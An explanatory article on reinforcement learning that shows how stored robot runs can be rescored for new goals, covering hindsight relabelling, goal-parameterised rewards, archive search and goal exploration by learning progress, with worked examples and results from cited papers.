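# Computing rewards for new goals from stored experience

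## Why one recorded run can be scored for many goals

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by acting and collecting rewards, which are numbers that measure how well it is doing. In the simplest version, the agent has one goal and the reward measures success at that goal only. Many useful agents, however, have to serve many goals. A delivery robot should go to whichever room its user names, and a robot arm should put a block wherever someone wants it. Practising every goal separately takes a lot of robot time, so since the early 1990s researchers have looked for ways to use the same experience for several goals. One way is to record what happened and later compute the reward it would have earned under a different goal.

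### A robot, a ball and the basic terms

*Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer, 2017) describes a wheeled robot that can push a ball around a walled space. Suppose the robot tries to push the ball to the right, but catches it at a bad angle and pushes it to the left. The run fails at its original goal but is still a good demonstration of how to push the ball left.

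This mishap illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. At each moment the robot is in some *state*, which here is a list of sensor readings that gives the position and speed of the robot and of the ball, and the distances to the walls. The robot then takes an *action*, which here is a set of motor speeds. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. This robot's policy is a small neural network, and the network's adjustable numbers are the policy parameters, written θ. A *run* is one execution of the policy from start to stop, and the run's *trajectory* is its full sequence of states and actions. Each step of the trajectory is a *transition*, which consists of a state, an action, and the state that came next.

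A *reward function* turns experience into a number. Where rewards arrive step by step, the agent tries to maximise their sum, the *return*, in which later rewards usually count for less. With a discount of 0.99 per step, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent gets a higher return by reaching it sooner (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). A *value function* estimates the expected return from a given state. A common variant, the Q-function, estimates it for a given state and first action. An agent with an accurate Q-function can act well by picking the action with the highest estimate.

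Many algorithms store their transitions in a *replay buffer* and use random samples from it to improve these estimates. The samples may come from an old version of the policy or from a policy with a different purpose. Learning about one policy from data produced by another is called *off-policy learning*. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) calls the policy that acts the *behaviour policy* and the policy being learned about the *target policy*. In the mishap with the ball, the behaviour policy was meant to push right, and the target policy of interest pushes left.

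### The goal affects the actions and nothing else

The ball rolled left because of where the robot hit it and how hard. The goal affected only the policy's choice of motor speeds. If the robot had sent the same motor speeds from the same starting position while aiming left, the ball would have rolled the same way. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) bases its method on this observation. Because the goal influences the agent's actions but not the dynamics of the environment, an off-policy algorithm can replay any trajectory with any goal.

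A little probability makes the claim exact. Murphy writes the chance of a trajectory as a product with one factor for the starting state and then, at every step, a factor for the policy's choice and a factor for the world's response. (There is also a factor for the reward, which can be left out here.) Give the policy a goal p as an extra input and the product becomes:

Pr(τ | p) = Pr(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀, p) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁, p) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

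Here τ is the trajectory, π is the policy, and T is the probability that the world moves to a particular next state after a particular action. The policy π depends on the goal, but T does not. If runs for two goals start from the same distribution of situations, everything except the π factors cancels when we divide a trajectory's probability under one goal by its probability under the other. Changing the goal therefore changes how often a given trajectory occurs, but not whether it is a true record of how the world responds.

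This depends on what counts as a goal. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes goals, which change only the reward function, from tasks, which may also change the dynamics. Pushing the ball right instead of left is a new goal, but pushing it on ice instead of carpet is a new task, and the argument above does not justify reusing the carpet data for it.

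Andrychowicz and colleagues give a borderline example. A hockey player shoots and the puck misses the net on the right side, but the same shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right. A net is a physical object, so moving it changes what the puck can bounce off. The reasoning still holds here because the puck never touched the net. Someone building a system should check whether the robot can bump into the target, since such a target is part of the dynamics as well as the goal.

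Termination needs the same care, because in an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, reaching the goal often ends the run and sends the agent back to a starting position, which changes what happens next. Sutton and colleagues avoid this with *pseudo-termination*, in which the learner computes a return as if the run had ended at some chosen point, while the actual run continues. Their example is a race evaluated as if it finished at the halfway mark, although the runners keep going.

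### The formal definition

Forestier and colleagues define a *goal-parameterised reward function* with four inputs:

r = R(p, c, θ, o)

- p is the goal, a vector of numbers that picks out one reward function from a family.
- c is the context, the situation in which the run began.
- θ is the vector of policy parameters that the agent used.
- o is the outcome, a vector of measurements that summarises the run, such as how far the ball moved.

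Their main assumption is that once the agent has c, θ and o, it can compute R for every p in the space of goals, not just for the commanded goal, the one it was pursuing at the time.

In the simplest version of the ball problem, the outcome is the ball's displacement d and the goal is a desired displacement p. The reward is exp(−‖p − d‖²), which equals 1 when d matches p and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows. Suppose the robot has made three runs, each an attempt to push the ball one unit to the right. In run A it pushed the ball left, in run B it missed the ball, and in run C it pushed the ball half a unit to the right.

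| Run | Ball's displacement | Reward for "right" (1, 0) | Reward for "left" (−1, 0) | Reward for "forward" (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0) | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| C | (0.5, 0) | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Forestier and colleagues give the rows and columns of such a table separate notation. Each row is a function of the goal alone, with the run fixed, and shows what that run was good for. Each column is an ordinary reward function for one goal, which the agent can use to rank every past run by how well it serves that goal. When someone thinks of a new goal, the agent can calculate a new column without moving the robot.

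Goals can be richer than a place for the ball to end up. In the fuller version of the example the outcome has three parts: the ball's displacement d₁, the smallest distance to a wall during the run d₂, and the energy spent d₃. A goal consists of a target displacement t and two weights, α and β, and the reward is:

R = α·exp(−‖t − d₁‖²) + β·d₂ + (1 − α − β)·exp(−d₃²)

With α = 0 and β = 1, the robot's only goal is to stay away from the walls. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, its goal is to move the ball by t and save energy, and the walls don't matter. The same stored run can be scored for both goals, even though the robot may have been pursuing neither when the run was recorded.

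In 2022, Forestier, Portelas and colleagues published the journal version of the paper under the same title. They shortened the definition to f_g(τ), the fitness of a trajectory τ for a goal g, which makes it plainer that a goal may concern anything that happened during the trajectory. They call the reuse of data across goals "a form of hindsight learning".

In the standard textbook problem, as Murphy describes it, the environment sends the reward to the agent. That reward applies to one goal, and the agent cannot have an old run scored again for another. In Forestier and colleagues' approach, the agent computes the reward itself. It can store c, θ and o while pursuing one goal, invent new goals later, and use the stored values to compute a reward for each.

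*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes "oracle access" to the reward function, meaning that the learner can evaluate it exactly for any goal. This is a substantial assumption, and it's easy to overlook because it is easily met in a simulator. It is reasonable when the reward is the displacement of a ball, but much less so when the reward is a customer's opinion of the robot, because the customer would have to come back and judge the old run again.

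The definition allows goals that cannot be achieved. Forestier and colleagues imagine a robot that sets itself the goal of moving the ball by (100, 100) inside a square ten units wide. The formula still assigns a reward to every run, and the robot may learn something from the attempt about goals it can reach.

**A valid score can be uninformative.** Run B in the table has the same score in every column because the robot never touched the ball, so the run cannot help it choose between left, right and forward. Forestier and colleagues warn that most settings of θ might produce runs of this kind. They also note that a policy chosen for one goal may yield less information about other goals than a policy chosen for those goals would.

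Their own robot experiment shows that a run's usefulness for other goals can vary. A humanoid arm faced two joysticks, one of which controlled a second robot that could hit a ball. Each five-second movement produced an outcome of 310 numbers, covering the trajectories of 15 objects, and the learner could score every movement for goals about any of them. When the arm pursued goals for the left joystick, it happened to reach the right joystick in about 5% of runs. When it pursued goals for the position of its own hand, it did so in about 0%. All of these runs could be validly scored for right-joystick goals, but hardly any of the hand runs contained a movement of the right joystick to learn from.

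### Whole runs and single transitions

There are two quite different ways to put recomputed rewards to work, and they need different records.

One way to reuse experience is to keep an *archive* of whole runs, each stored as context, policy parameters θ and outcome. Given a new goal, the agent scores the archived runs and starts from the policy that did best. The score can depend on the entire run, as the smallest distance to a wall does, so it may not be computable from any single transition. The agent doesn't have to work out what some other policy would have done, because it can execute the stored θ again.

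The other is to *relabel* single transitions in a replay buffer. The learner replaces the commanded goal with another, recomputes the reward for that step, and trains a value function that takes the goal as an input. One step of the robot rolling toward the ball may earn no reward under any goal, so the learner can judge the step's value only by estimating what can follow. It makes this estimate by *bootstrapping*, which means updating the estimate at one state from the estimate at the next.

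Relabelling also makes the data off-policy, as Matthews and colleagues note, because a policy aiming left would generally have chosen different actions from the ones on record. Q-learning, a standard off-policy algorithm, copes with this through the form of its update. For a transition from s to s′ under action a, it moves its estimate for goal p toward

r_p + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, p)

where r_p is the recomputed reward and γ is the discount. The record supplies s, a and s′, which are facts about the world. The next action a′ comes from the maximisation, so the update never asks what the robot actually did next, or why.

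This extra machinery lets the learner use short stretches of a run. Sutton and colleagues observe that the behaviour policy will match a given target policy only now and then, and rarely for more than a few steps in a row. A method that needed a complete matching run would therefore discard nearly all the data. Schaul and colleagues likewise note that policy search methods, which adjust a policy directly, need separate complete episodes for each goal, while bootstrapping can in principle learn about all goals from any behaviour.

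### Where the idea came from

The version for transitions is much older than the general statements of 2017. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented DG-learning, an algorithm for an agent whose goal keeps changing. It keeps a table DG(s, a, p), the estimated number of steps from state s to goal state p if the agent begins with action a. A companion paper of the same year, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, gives the update that follows a step from s to s′, with η as the learning rate:

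DG(s, a, p) ← (1 − η)·DG(s, a, p) + η·(1 + min over a′ of DG(s′, a′, p))

The important information in a step of experience is how the state s, the action a and the next state s′ are related. The goal, in Kaelbling's words, is "relevant only for bookkeeping purposes", so the algorithm can run the update for every goal in the table after every step. This *all-goals update* doesn't help with the goal the agent is currently pursuing, but it helps when the goal changes. Kaelbling reports that DG-learning with all-goals updates learned changing goals from an order of magnitude less data than ordinary Q-learning.

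The table can become very large. In a world with four actions and 1,000 states, each of which can be a goal, it has four million entries, and each step triggers a thousand updates, one per goal. Kaelbling suggested updating only some of the goals when updating all of them would take too much computation.

Horde, which Sutton and colleagues built in 2011, replaced the table with approximate value functions and ran on a physical robot. It consists of many small learners, called demons, that all learn from one stream of experience. Each demon has its own target policy, reward function and termination rule. The rewards need not describe goals in the everyday sense. In a board game, for example, a demon that receives 1 per move and nothing at the end learns to predict how long the game will last. But someone has to specify each demon, and unless the demons share parameters, what one learns does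 not help the others.

Schaul and colleagues removed that limit in 2015 by making the goal an input. Their universal value function approximator, which they describe as an infinite Horde, is a single function V(s, g), typically a neural network, that estimates the value of any state s for any goal g. It can estimate values for goals it never trained on, with mixed success. In a maze of four rooms, a network trained on goals in three of them reached 24% of optimal policy quality on goals in the fourth, on a scale where random behaviour scores zero. They could train such a network by applying Q-learning updates to randomly paired stored transitions and goals, though this could become unstable.

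In 2017, Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer described this reuse in general form for whole runs, and Andrychowicz and colleagues did so for transitions. Their method, hindsight experience replay, relabels transitions with a few goals that the run achieved. Matthews and colleagues call it the ubiquitous method where rewards are binary. They attribute the decline of Kaelbling's all-goals update to the amount of computation it required, and they revive it by having one network output the values for every goal at once. With 512 goals, learning about all of them this way ran 34% slower than learning about one. Simply relabelling every transition 512 times was 264 times slower than their method.

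## What to record, and how to write a reward that can be computed later

An agent can score an old run only if it stored everything the reward depends on. Suppose the ball-pushing robot stores only the ball's displacement, and its owner later wants to know how to move the ball with little energy. In two of the stored runs, the ball moved by (0.5, 0). The robot used 0.5 units of energy in one and 3 units in the other, but the two records are identical. Any formula would give both runs the same score, so the owner has to run the robot again and record its energy use.

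Before collecting data, you can check the planned record against goals that someone might name later. If two runs could deserve different scores for one of those goals but leave the same record, the record needs another measurement.

The agent must also hold the reward function itself, in a form that it can apply to stored data. Andrychowicz and colleagues list the function r(s, a, g) among the inputs to hindsight experience replay, next to the learning algorithm. (If a language model judges the runs, the record has to be something the model can read.)

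### One run, three goals

The fuller ball example scores a run by its displacement d₁, smallest wall distance d₂ and energy use d₃, for a goal made up of a target t and weights α and β:

R = α·exp(−‖t − d₁‖²) + β·d₂ + (1 − α − β)·exp(−d₃²)

Take a run in which the ball moved by (0.5, 0), the robot came within 0.3 of a wall, and it used 1 unit of energy. The same three measurements give a score for each of these goals:

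| Goal (t, α, β) | Meaning | Ball term | Wall term | Energy term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ((1, 1), 0, 1) | Stay away from walls | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| ((0.5, 0), 1, 0) | Move the ball by (0.5, 0) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| ((1, 1), 0.5, 0) | Move the ball by (1, 1) and save energy | 0.143 | 0 | 0.184 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the squared distance between target and result is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. Half of exp(−1.25) is 0.143, and half of exp(−1) is 0.184. If the robot had not recorded its energy use, it could still have scored the run for the other two goals, which give energy no weight.

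A computable reward can still favor the wrong behavior. If the goal is to move the ball by (1, 1) and save energy, a robot that never moves gets 0.07 for the ball term (half of exp(−2)) and 0.5 for the energy term, for a total of 0.57. This is higher than the score of the run in the table, and higher than the 0.51 for a run that moves the ball exactly to the target with 2 units of energy. An agent searching its archive for the highest reward would therefore choose the run in which the robot did nothing.

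Stored runs at least let the owner fix this mistake without collecting new data. Raising α to 0.9 drops the idle run to 0.22 and lifts the perfect push to 0.90.

The units also matter, because the wall term is a raw distance, while the ball and energy terms can't exceed their weights. If the robot measured d₂ in centimetres instead of metres, the wall term would be a hundred times larger and would outweigh the others. A designer who wants to combine several measurements should first put them on comparable scales.

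### Four families of goals

The ball formula is one way to build a reward from measurements. In the 2022 version of their paper, Forestier and colleagues describe four more general patterns. They call each measurement a feature φ(τ) of the trajectory τ, and the reward for goal g is f_g(τ). In slightly simplified notation:

- **Maximise a feature:** f_g(τ) = φᵢ(τ). The goal just names the feature, such as the agent's speed or the number of objects it collected.
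- **Match a target:** f_g(τ) = −‖φᵢ(τ) − v‖. The goal names a feature and a target value v, such as a position for the ball or a spectrum for a sound.
- **Maximise one feature while another stays in a region:** f_g(τ) = φᵢ(τ) if φⱼ(τ) lies in the region, and 0 otherwise. An example is to go as fast as possible with a certain pattern of leg movements.
- **Combine goals conditionally:** f_g(τ) = f₁(τ) if f₂(τ) < f₃(τ), and f₄(τ) otherwise. Each f on the right is itself a reward for some goal. This allows goals such as making the ball follow a target without going too near walls or holes.

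The region pattern gives every run outside the region a score of zero, which causes a problem when valid runs can score below zero. For example, if the feature to maximise is minus the energy used, every run inside the region has a negative score, so the runs that broke the constraint rank highest. Replacing the zero with a score lower than any valid run can get solves the problem.

All four patterns compute the reward only from features of the trajectory, so an agent that has stored those features can define any number of new targets, regions and combinations later. But it can compute a new feature for old runs only if it kept enough of the raw trajectories.

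### Raw trajectories or summaries

Storing summaries instead of full trajectories saves little space for ordinary sensor readings. In one experiment, Forestier and colleagues simulated an arm that could pick up sticks and use them to move toys. Each run lasted 50 steps, and 31 numbers described the hand and the objects at each step. For 100,000 runs at four bytes per number, the final positions take up 12 megabytes and the full trajectories 620 megabytes. Video would take much more space, about 25 gigabytes for one 70-by-70-pixel greyscale image per step.

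A better reason to have summaries is that the agent searches them and picks its goals from the same space, and small spaces are easier to cover. Forestier and colleagues compared goals about final positions (31 numbers) with trajectory goals, which cover positions at five moments during the run (155 numbers). With final-position goals, the agents explored one of the sticks slightly better, and their results for the toy that this stick could move had a similar median but varied about twice as much between agents. The researchers' explanation is that trajectory goals make an agent try more varied movements, so it discovers hard-to-reach objects more often but explores them more slowly.

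The physical robot had to record positions at several moments during each movement, not only at the end. Its joysticks spring back when the arm lets go, so a joystick ends up in the same place whether or not the arm moved it. With only final positions, a goal such as "push the joystick to the right" would have given every run the same score.

Even that summary can miss things. If the robot stores only five moments out of 50, it may scrape a wall between two stored moments, and the stored distances will still look safe. It is sensible to keep both a short summary for searching and the raw trajectory for computing new features. The raw trajectory should include the actions, since energy use may depend on motor commands, and every object in view, since any of them may become the goal later.

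### Rewards that depend on the whole run

Q-learning and similar algorithms assume that rewards are *Markovian*, meaning that the reward for a step depends only on the state, the action and perhaps the next state. Forestier and colleagues note in the 2017 version that their rewards are generally not Markovian, because the rewards depend on the outcome of the whole run.

For example, suppose a run is scored by the robot's smallest distance to a wall. Two runs bring the robot to the same place at the same speed, but in one of them it scraped a wall on the way. The same actions now have the same physical effects in both runs, but the scraped run can no longer score above 0, while the other still can. A value function Q(s, a, p) takes in the state, the action and the goal, which are the same in both cases, so it gives both the same value, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

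This rules out relabelling single transitions from a shuffled replay buffer, but it causes no trouble for an archive of whole runs.

The designer can also make the rewards Markovian again by adding the missing history to the state. For the ball formula, the designer could add the smallest wall distance so far, the energy used so far, the ball's starting position and the time left. The reward then depends only on the final state, and the learner can assign it to the last step. To add these variables to old data, the designer must know which run each transition came from and where in the run it belongs. A replay buffer should therefore store a run number and a step number with every transition, even if the first algorithm that uses it needs neither.

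### Goals as states and goals as conditions

Many goals concern only a single state, such as having a cube on a mark. The designer then has to decide how much of that state the goal should specify.

The strictest reward requires the whole state to match the goal. *Planning as Descent* (2025) states this convention for learning from fixed datasets: the reward is 1 if the current state equals the goal state and 0 otherwise, and a goal is never just a subset of features such as object positions. Every stored state can then serve as a goal, and nobody has to specify which features matter. But a robot that has to put a cube on a mark must also match the arm position, joint speeds and gripper opening in the goal state.

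Andrychowicz and colleagues use a more flexible definition. Each goal g has a *predicate* f_g, a function that returns 1 for states that satisfy the goal and 0 for all others. They also assume a mapping m that takes any state s to a goal that s satisfies, so that f_g(s) = 1 when g = m(s). For example, if the state is a point (x, y) and the goal specifies only x, then m((x, y)) = x. In their robot-arm experiments, a goal was a position for a box or puck, the predicate allowed a small error, and m returned the object's position from the state.

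The agent needs only the predicate to score a run for a goal that someone has named. Relabeling a failed run with a goal it did achieve also requires the mapping.

Andrychowicz and colleagues expected the mapping to be easy to supply in most cases, but it isn't in *ACTRCE* (2019). The agent sees a 3-D world as first-person video, and its goal is to walk up to a particular object. No subset of the pixels represents being near that object, so the mapping can't just copy part of the state.

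A goal can also be a condition that many states satisfy in different ways. Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025), in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, tested this on planning problems such as stacking blocks. A state is a set of facts, for example that block A is on block B, and a goal is a set of facts that must all hold at once. The agents learned from failed attempts by relabelling them with achieved goals, which the researchers defined in three ways:

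| Relabelled goal | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| The whole state reached | 51.0% |
| The facts from the original goal that came true | 82.4% |
| The same pattern of facts, with any objects | 78.6% |

There were 1,500 test problems, and the figures come from the best of ten trained models in each domain. LAMA, a conventional planning program, solved 80.8%. Whole-state goals did badly, probably because they require much that the original goal doesn't, such as a particular position for every block.

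The best condition depends on the problem. In a maze, the goal was a single fact, the agent's location. A failed attempt did not make that fact true, so there was nothing to relabel, and 120 hours of training produced no successful run. The pattern version could swap in the location the agent had reached, and it learned to solve every test maze.

In Forestier and colleagues' stick-and-toy experiment, setting goals for one object at a time seems to have helped mainly by giving agents a target object to base variations of old movements on. Over whole runs, these agents explored about 60% of the positions of one stick, against about 11% for agents that set goals for all objects at once. But the one-object agents also had a better way of varying old movements, which kept everything up to the moment the target object started to move. Without it, they explored only 13%.

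### Choosing the relevant coordinates later

With a fixed mapping, the designer must decide before training which parts of the state count toward the goal. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) postpones that decision until someone uses the trained agent. Its method, goal-set hindsight relabelling (GS-HER), uses the fact that an agent that reaches a state has also satisfied every condition that the state meets.

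In GS-HER, a goal has two parts: a reference state g and a *query* q. The query is a list of zeros and ones, one for each coordinate of the state, in which a 1 means that the coordinate counts. A state s′ is a success if

(1/n) · Σᵢ qᵢ·(s′ᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε

where n is the number of ones and ε is the permitted error. If the query is all ones, the goal is the whole state again. For a robot whose state has 28 coordinates, one stored state can serve as the reference for 2²⁸ − 1 queries, or about 268 million.

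During training, the learner takes a stored transition, picks a reference state in the usual way, draws a random query, and uses the formula to decide whether the transition succeeded. The network receives the query along with the goal, and learned filler values replace the coordinates the query doesn't select. In the standard version, 15% of queries select every coordinate, 15% select a random set, and 70% select up to four blocks of neighbouring coordinates. Nobody has to label which numbers describe the cube and which describe the arm, and the rest of the learning algorithm stays the same.

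Vélez García and colleagues tested GS-HER with five learning algorithms on tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for learning to reach goals from fixed datasets. They compared it with whole-state goals and with goals that contained only the coordinates used in the official test. These are the success rates, averaged over the five algorithms:

| Tasks | Whole-state goals | GS-HER | Official coordinates only |
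|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects (5 tasks) | 24.5% | 55.0% | 60.6% |
| Moving a point through a maze (2 tasks) | 47.2% | 47.5% | 47.6% |
| Walking a four-legged robot through a maze (1 task) | 55.4% | 49.8% | 80.0% |

In the object tasks, success depends on the objects, but the state also includes the arm and gripper. GS-HER recovered most of the benefit of knowing in advance which coordinates matter. In the point mazes, the state contains little besides the position, so there were almost no irrelevant coordinates to ignore.

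The average fell for the walking robot, although GS-HER should have helped because the robot's state is full of joint readings that don't matter for reaching a place. The effect varied a lot between algorithms. One dropped from 82% to 54%, while another rose from 18% to 44%. When the queries followed labelled groups, such as the robot's pose, instead of arbitrary blocks, the average for this task rose to 68%. The same labels didn't change the average for the object tasks.

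The researchers also tested whether one model trained on a single-cube task could satisfy seven different conditions. It put the gripper in a requested position 98% of the time, compared with 78% for a model trained on whole-state goals, and lifted the cube to a requested position 99% of the time, compared with 65%. But when the condition covered both the cube's position and its rotation, it succeeded only 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the whole-state model.

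Vélez García and colleagues suggest that gaps in the data or interference between variables cause such failures. The way they draw queries may also contribute. The coordinates for the cube's position and rotation lie in two separate short groups, and the blocks are too long to select exactly those two. In contrast, the gripper's position and rotation coordinates are next to each other, and the model satisfied the condition on both 99% of the time.

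GS-HER needs no extra recording because the datasets already contain full states, but the reward threshold must match the units of the recorded positions. The official test allows the cube to be up to 0.04 metres from its target. OGBench multiplies positions by ten before reporting them, so the correct threshold for the recorded numbers is 0.40, and 0.04 would be ten times too strict. The evaluation also counted a run as successful if the condition held at any moment, so checking for success requires states from the whole run, not just the final one.

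### Goal spaces learned from images

Selecting coordinates works only if the state has meaningful coordinates, which a camera image does not. The pixel-by-pixel distance between two images is a poor measure of how much the objects' positions differ between them.

*Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (Péré, Sigaud and colleagues, 2018) had the agent learn its own coordinates. The agent controlled a simulated seven-joint arm that could move a ball or, in a second version, an arrow. Before using the arm, it learned to compress 70-by-70-pixel images of the object in random places into a few numbers each. One of the methods was an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct an image after passing it through a narrow layer. The compressed image served as the outcome of a run, a goal was a point in the same space, and the agent scored the run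 by the distance between the two. It could therefore score old runs for goals it chose later.

With ten numbers per image, agents using any but one of the compression methods explored about as well as agents using hand-designed coordinates, or better. In one pair of example runs, an agent with a learned goal space found about 2,400 movements that shifted the ball, while the agent with hand-designed coordinates found about 1,600.

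The setting was easy, though, because the scene held one object, the training images covered every position evenly, and the arm was invisible. Since the images didn't show the arm, an agent with this record could not score a goal about the arm's final posture, just as an agent that records only final positions can't score a goal about energy. Péré and colleagues also froze the compression before exploration began. An agent that retrains its compression later needs the original images so it can encode them again, because its old compressed outcomes no longer match its new goals.

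More recent work examines what a learned description of a goal has to preserve. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) describe a goal by how long it takes to get there from every state. In a row of four rooms, for example, the third room becomes (2, 1, 0, 1). They prove that this description contains enough information to act optimally. They also prove, under some technical assumptions, that it ignores noise irrelevant to reaching the goal, such as a flickering lamp in the third room that doesn't affect travel times.

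Listing every travel time is impractical in a large world, so Park and colleagues train a network to estimate the times and give its internal description of the goal to the policy. This improved results on 20 OGBench tasks, some with image inputs. The description only specifies the policy's goal. The reward still depends on whether the agent has reached the goal state, whereas Péré and colleagues measure success by distance in a learned space.

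Systems in which a high-level policy sets goals for a low-level one usually learn their goal descriptions from value estimates. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) argues that these descriptions must also preserve what the low-level policy needs to choose its actions. For example, if one goal is to a robot's left and another is equally far to its right, the robot could not choose a direction from a description that kept only the distance.

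In *TwinJEPA* (2026), the policy receives a learned variable z that stands for a goal or a task. The goal need not correspond to any particular state, and each z has its own reward function. Training draws many values of z before anyone has specified a real task. Once someone specifies one, the system has to infer which z fits it.

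## Finding a policy for a new goal by searching the archive

The simplest way to use an archive is to look up the run that did best at the new goal and execute its policy again. Suppose the ball-pushing robot has made three runs from the same starting position, and has stored the context, the policy parameters θ and the ball's displacement for each. Its owner asks it to move the ball by (0.5, 0.5), and later by (−0.5, 0). These are the distances between what happened and what the owner wants:

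| Run | Ball's displacement | Distance to (0.5, 0.5) | Distance to (−0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0) | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 2 | (−0.4, 0.1) | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.10 | 1.21 |

The robot retrieves θ from run 3 for the first goal and from run 2 for the second, without doing any new runs.

If a miss of 0.14 is too large, the robot has to practise. It adds a little random noise to the θ from run 2, executes the result, and stores it as run 4. If run 4 moves the ball by (−0.48, 0.02), it becomes the best match for the second goal. If it moves the ball by (−0.3, 0.4), it is a worse match, but the robot keeps it because it may be the best match for a later goal.

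The full procedure is:

1. Observe the context c and take a goal g.
2. Score every stored run for g.
3. Retrieve θ from the best run.
4. Add noise to θ.
5. Execute the new policy and measure the outcome o.
6. Store c, the new θ and o.

The three runs above all began in the same way. When the starting situation, or context, varies, a good match also has to come from a similar context. Forestier and colleagues therefore join the context and the outcome into one list of numbers, then look for the stored list closest to the current context and the desired outcome. This is called a *nearest-neighbour search*.

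The scale of the numbers then affects which run the search picks. Suppose the ball started 0.6 units from its current position in run 3, and exactly at its current position in run 1. For the goal (0.5, 0.5), this puts run 3 at distance √(0.10² + 0.60²) = 0.61, so the search picks run 1, at 0.58. That is a bad choice if the ball rolls the same way from both places, but it may be a good one if there is a wall nearby. The designer sets how much a difference in context counts by scaling the context numbers up or down.

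The search takes little computation. Because their rewards are negative distances, Forestier and colleagues can use a kd-tree, a data structure that finds the nearest point without measuring the distance to all of them. For a reward that mixes ball position, wall distance and energy, the agent can apply the formula to every stored run, which takes far less time than one robot movement. A Raspberry Pi 3, a small and very cheap computer, was enough for the 20,000 runs of their physical robot experiment.

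### How the archive fills up

A search can't return a movement the robot has never tried, so the archive has to cover many outcomes before it is useful. In an *intrinsically motivated goal exploration process*, the agent builds this coverage by setting its own goals and pursuing them with the procedure above. "Intrinsically motivated" means the agent chooses goals using a measure it computes itself, such as how fast it is improving.

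Forestier and colleagues use two loops that run at the same time. The exploration loop gathers varied runs. It must use each new run immediately, but its policies needn't be precise. The exploitation loop trains a final policy on the whole archive, and it can use a slower method, such as training a deep neural network, that may generalise better to goals between the stored ones. In their experiments, however, the final policy is the archive search without the noise, so the results below cover exploration and lookup but not the slower training.

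Even random goals lead the agent toward new outcomes. Early on, the stored outcomes fill a small region of the goal space, so a random goal usually lies outside it, and the nearest stored outcome is at the region's edge. The agent therefore spends much of its time varying its most unusual runs. Forestier and colleagues point out that novelty search, an evolutionary method that deliberately varies the most unusual individuals, works for the same reason.

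Adding noise to every parameter works poorly for movements that involve a tool. In their simulated arm, 20 parameters control a movement, and each has most of its effect at a particular time. If the agent changes all of them, the hand usually misses the stick, and the agent learns nothing about what the stick can do. Their *stepping-stone preserving mutation* adds noise only to the parameters that take effect after the target object began to move in the earlier run, so the arm still grasps the stick and then does something new with it.

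With this approach, agents trying to move the stick succeeded in 95% of runs by the end of training, compared with 7% when noise affected the whole movement. For a toy that the arm could reach only with the stick, the figures were 53% and 0.9%.

### Choosing goals by learning progress

Some goals waste practice time because the agent has already mastered them or can't achieve them. Forestier and colleagues' agent avoids both by estimating its *learning progress* for each object. It makes one run in five without noise and compares the result with what happened the last time it had a similar goal in a similar context:

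progress = f_g(new run) − f_g(earlier run)

Both runs are scored on the current goal g. Suppose the agent wants the stick at a certain point and leaves it 0.1 units away. When it pursued the most similar earlier goal, it left the stick 0.4 units from that same point. Since the reward is minus the distance, the progress is −0.1 − (−0.4) = 0.3.

The agent keeps a running average of its progress on each object. It picks a random object 20% of the time and otherwise favours objects with high averages, then draws a random goal for the chosen object. An object that never moves has zero progress. One that moves on its own, like a simulated cat, gives high and low values that mostly cancel. Objects that the agent has learned to control also lose priority once the agent stops improving.

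In 2016, Forestier and Oudeyer introduced this approach of practising one object at a time and called it model babbling. The version that picks objects by learning progress is called *active model babbling*.

### Experiments with an arm, Minecraft and a real robot

The 2022 paper tests these ideas in three places where an agent has to master one object before it can reach another:

- **Simulated arm.** The arm with sticks and toys has a magnetic stick for moving a magnetic toy and a Velcro stick for a Velcro toy. Of the 15 objects, 10 are distractors that the arm can't influence. Each agent made 100,000 runs, with 100 agents per condition.
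- **Minecraft.** In each ten-second run, an agent in this block-building game can cross an arena with water holes, pick up a pickaxe, break diamond blocks, and push a cart that stands behind them. Each agent made 40,000 runs, with 42 agents in the two main conditions and 20 in each of the others.
- **Physical robot.** The humanoid arm again faces two joysticks. The right one controls a toy robot that can push a ball, which can trigger lights and sounds. Each agent made 20,000 runs, with between 6 and 23 agents per condition.

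The researchers compared six ways of choosing what to do. In "final object only", every goal concerned one difficult object (the magnetic toy, the cart or the ball). In "all objects at once", each goal specified an outcome for everything in the scene, and the agents also used plain noise. In "designed order", the researchers set which objects the agent practised and when, from easy to hard, leaving out the distractors.

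Exploration is the percentage of cells that an agent reached in a grid of possible outcomes, except for the cart, where it is the number of different outcomes. The grids differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable. These are the medians:

| Object | Random actions | Final object only | All objects at once | Random object | Learning progress | Designed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
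| Arm: magnetic stick | 0 | 0 | 11 | 36 | 61 | 67 |
| Arm: magnetic toy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Minecraft: pickaxe | 6 | 7 | 15 | 35 | 45 | 51 |
| Minecraft: blocks | 3 | 3 | 11 | 77 | 84 | 100 |
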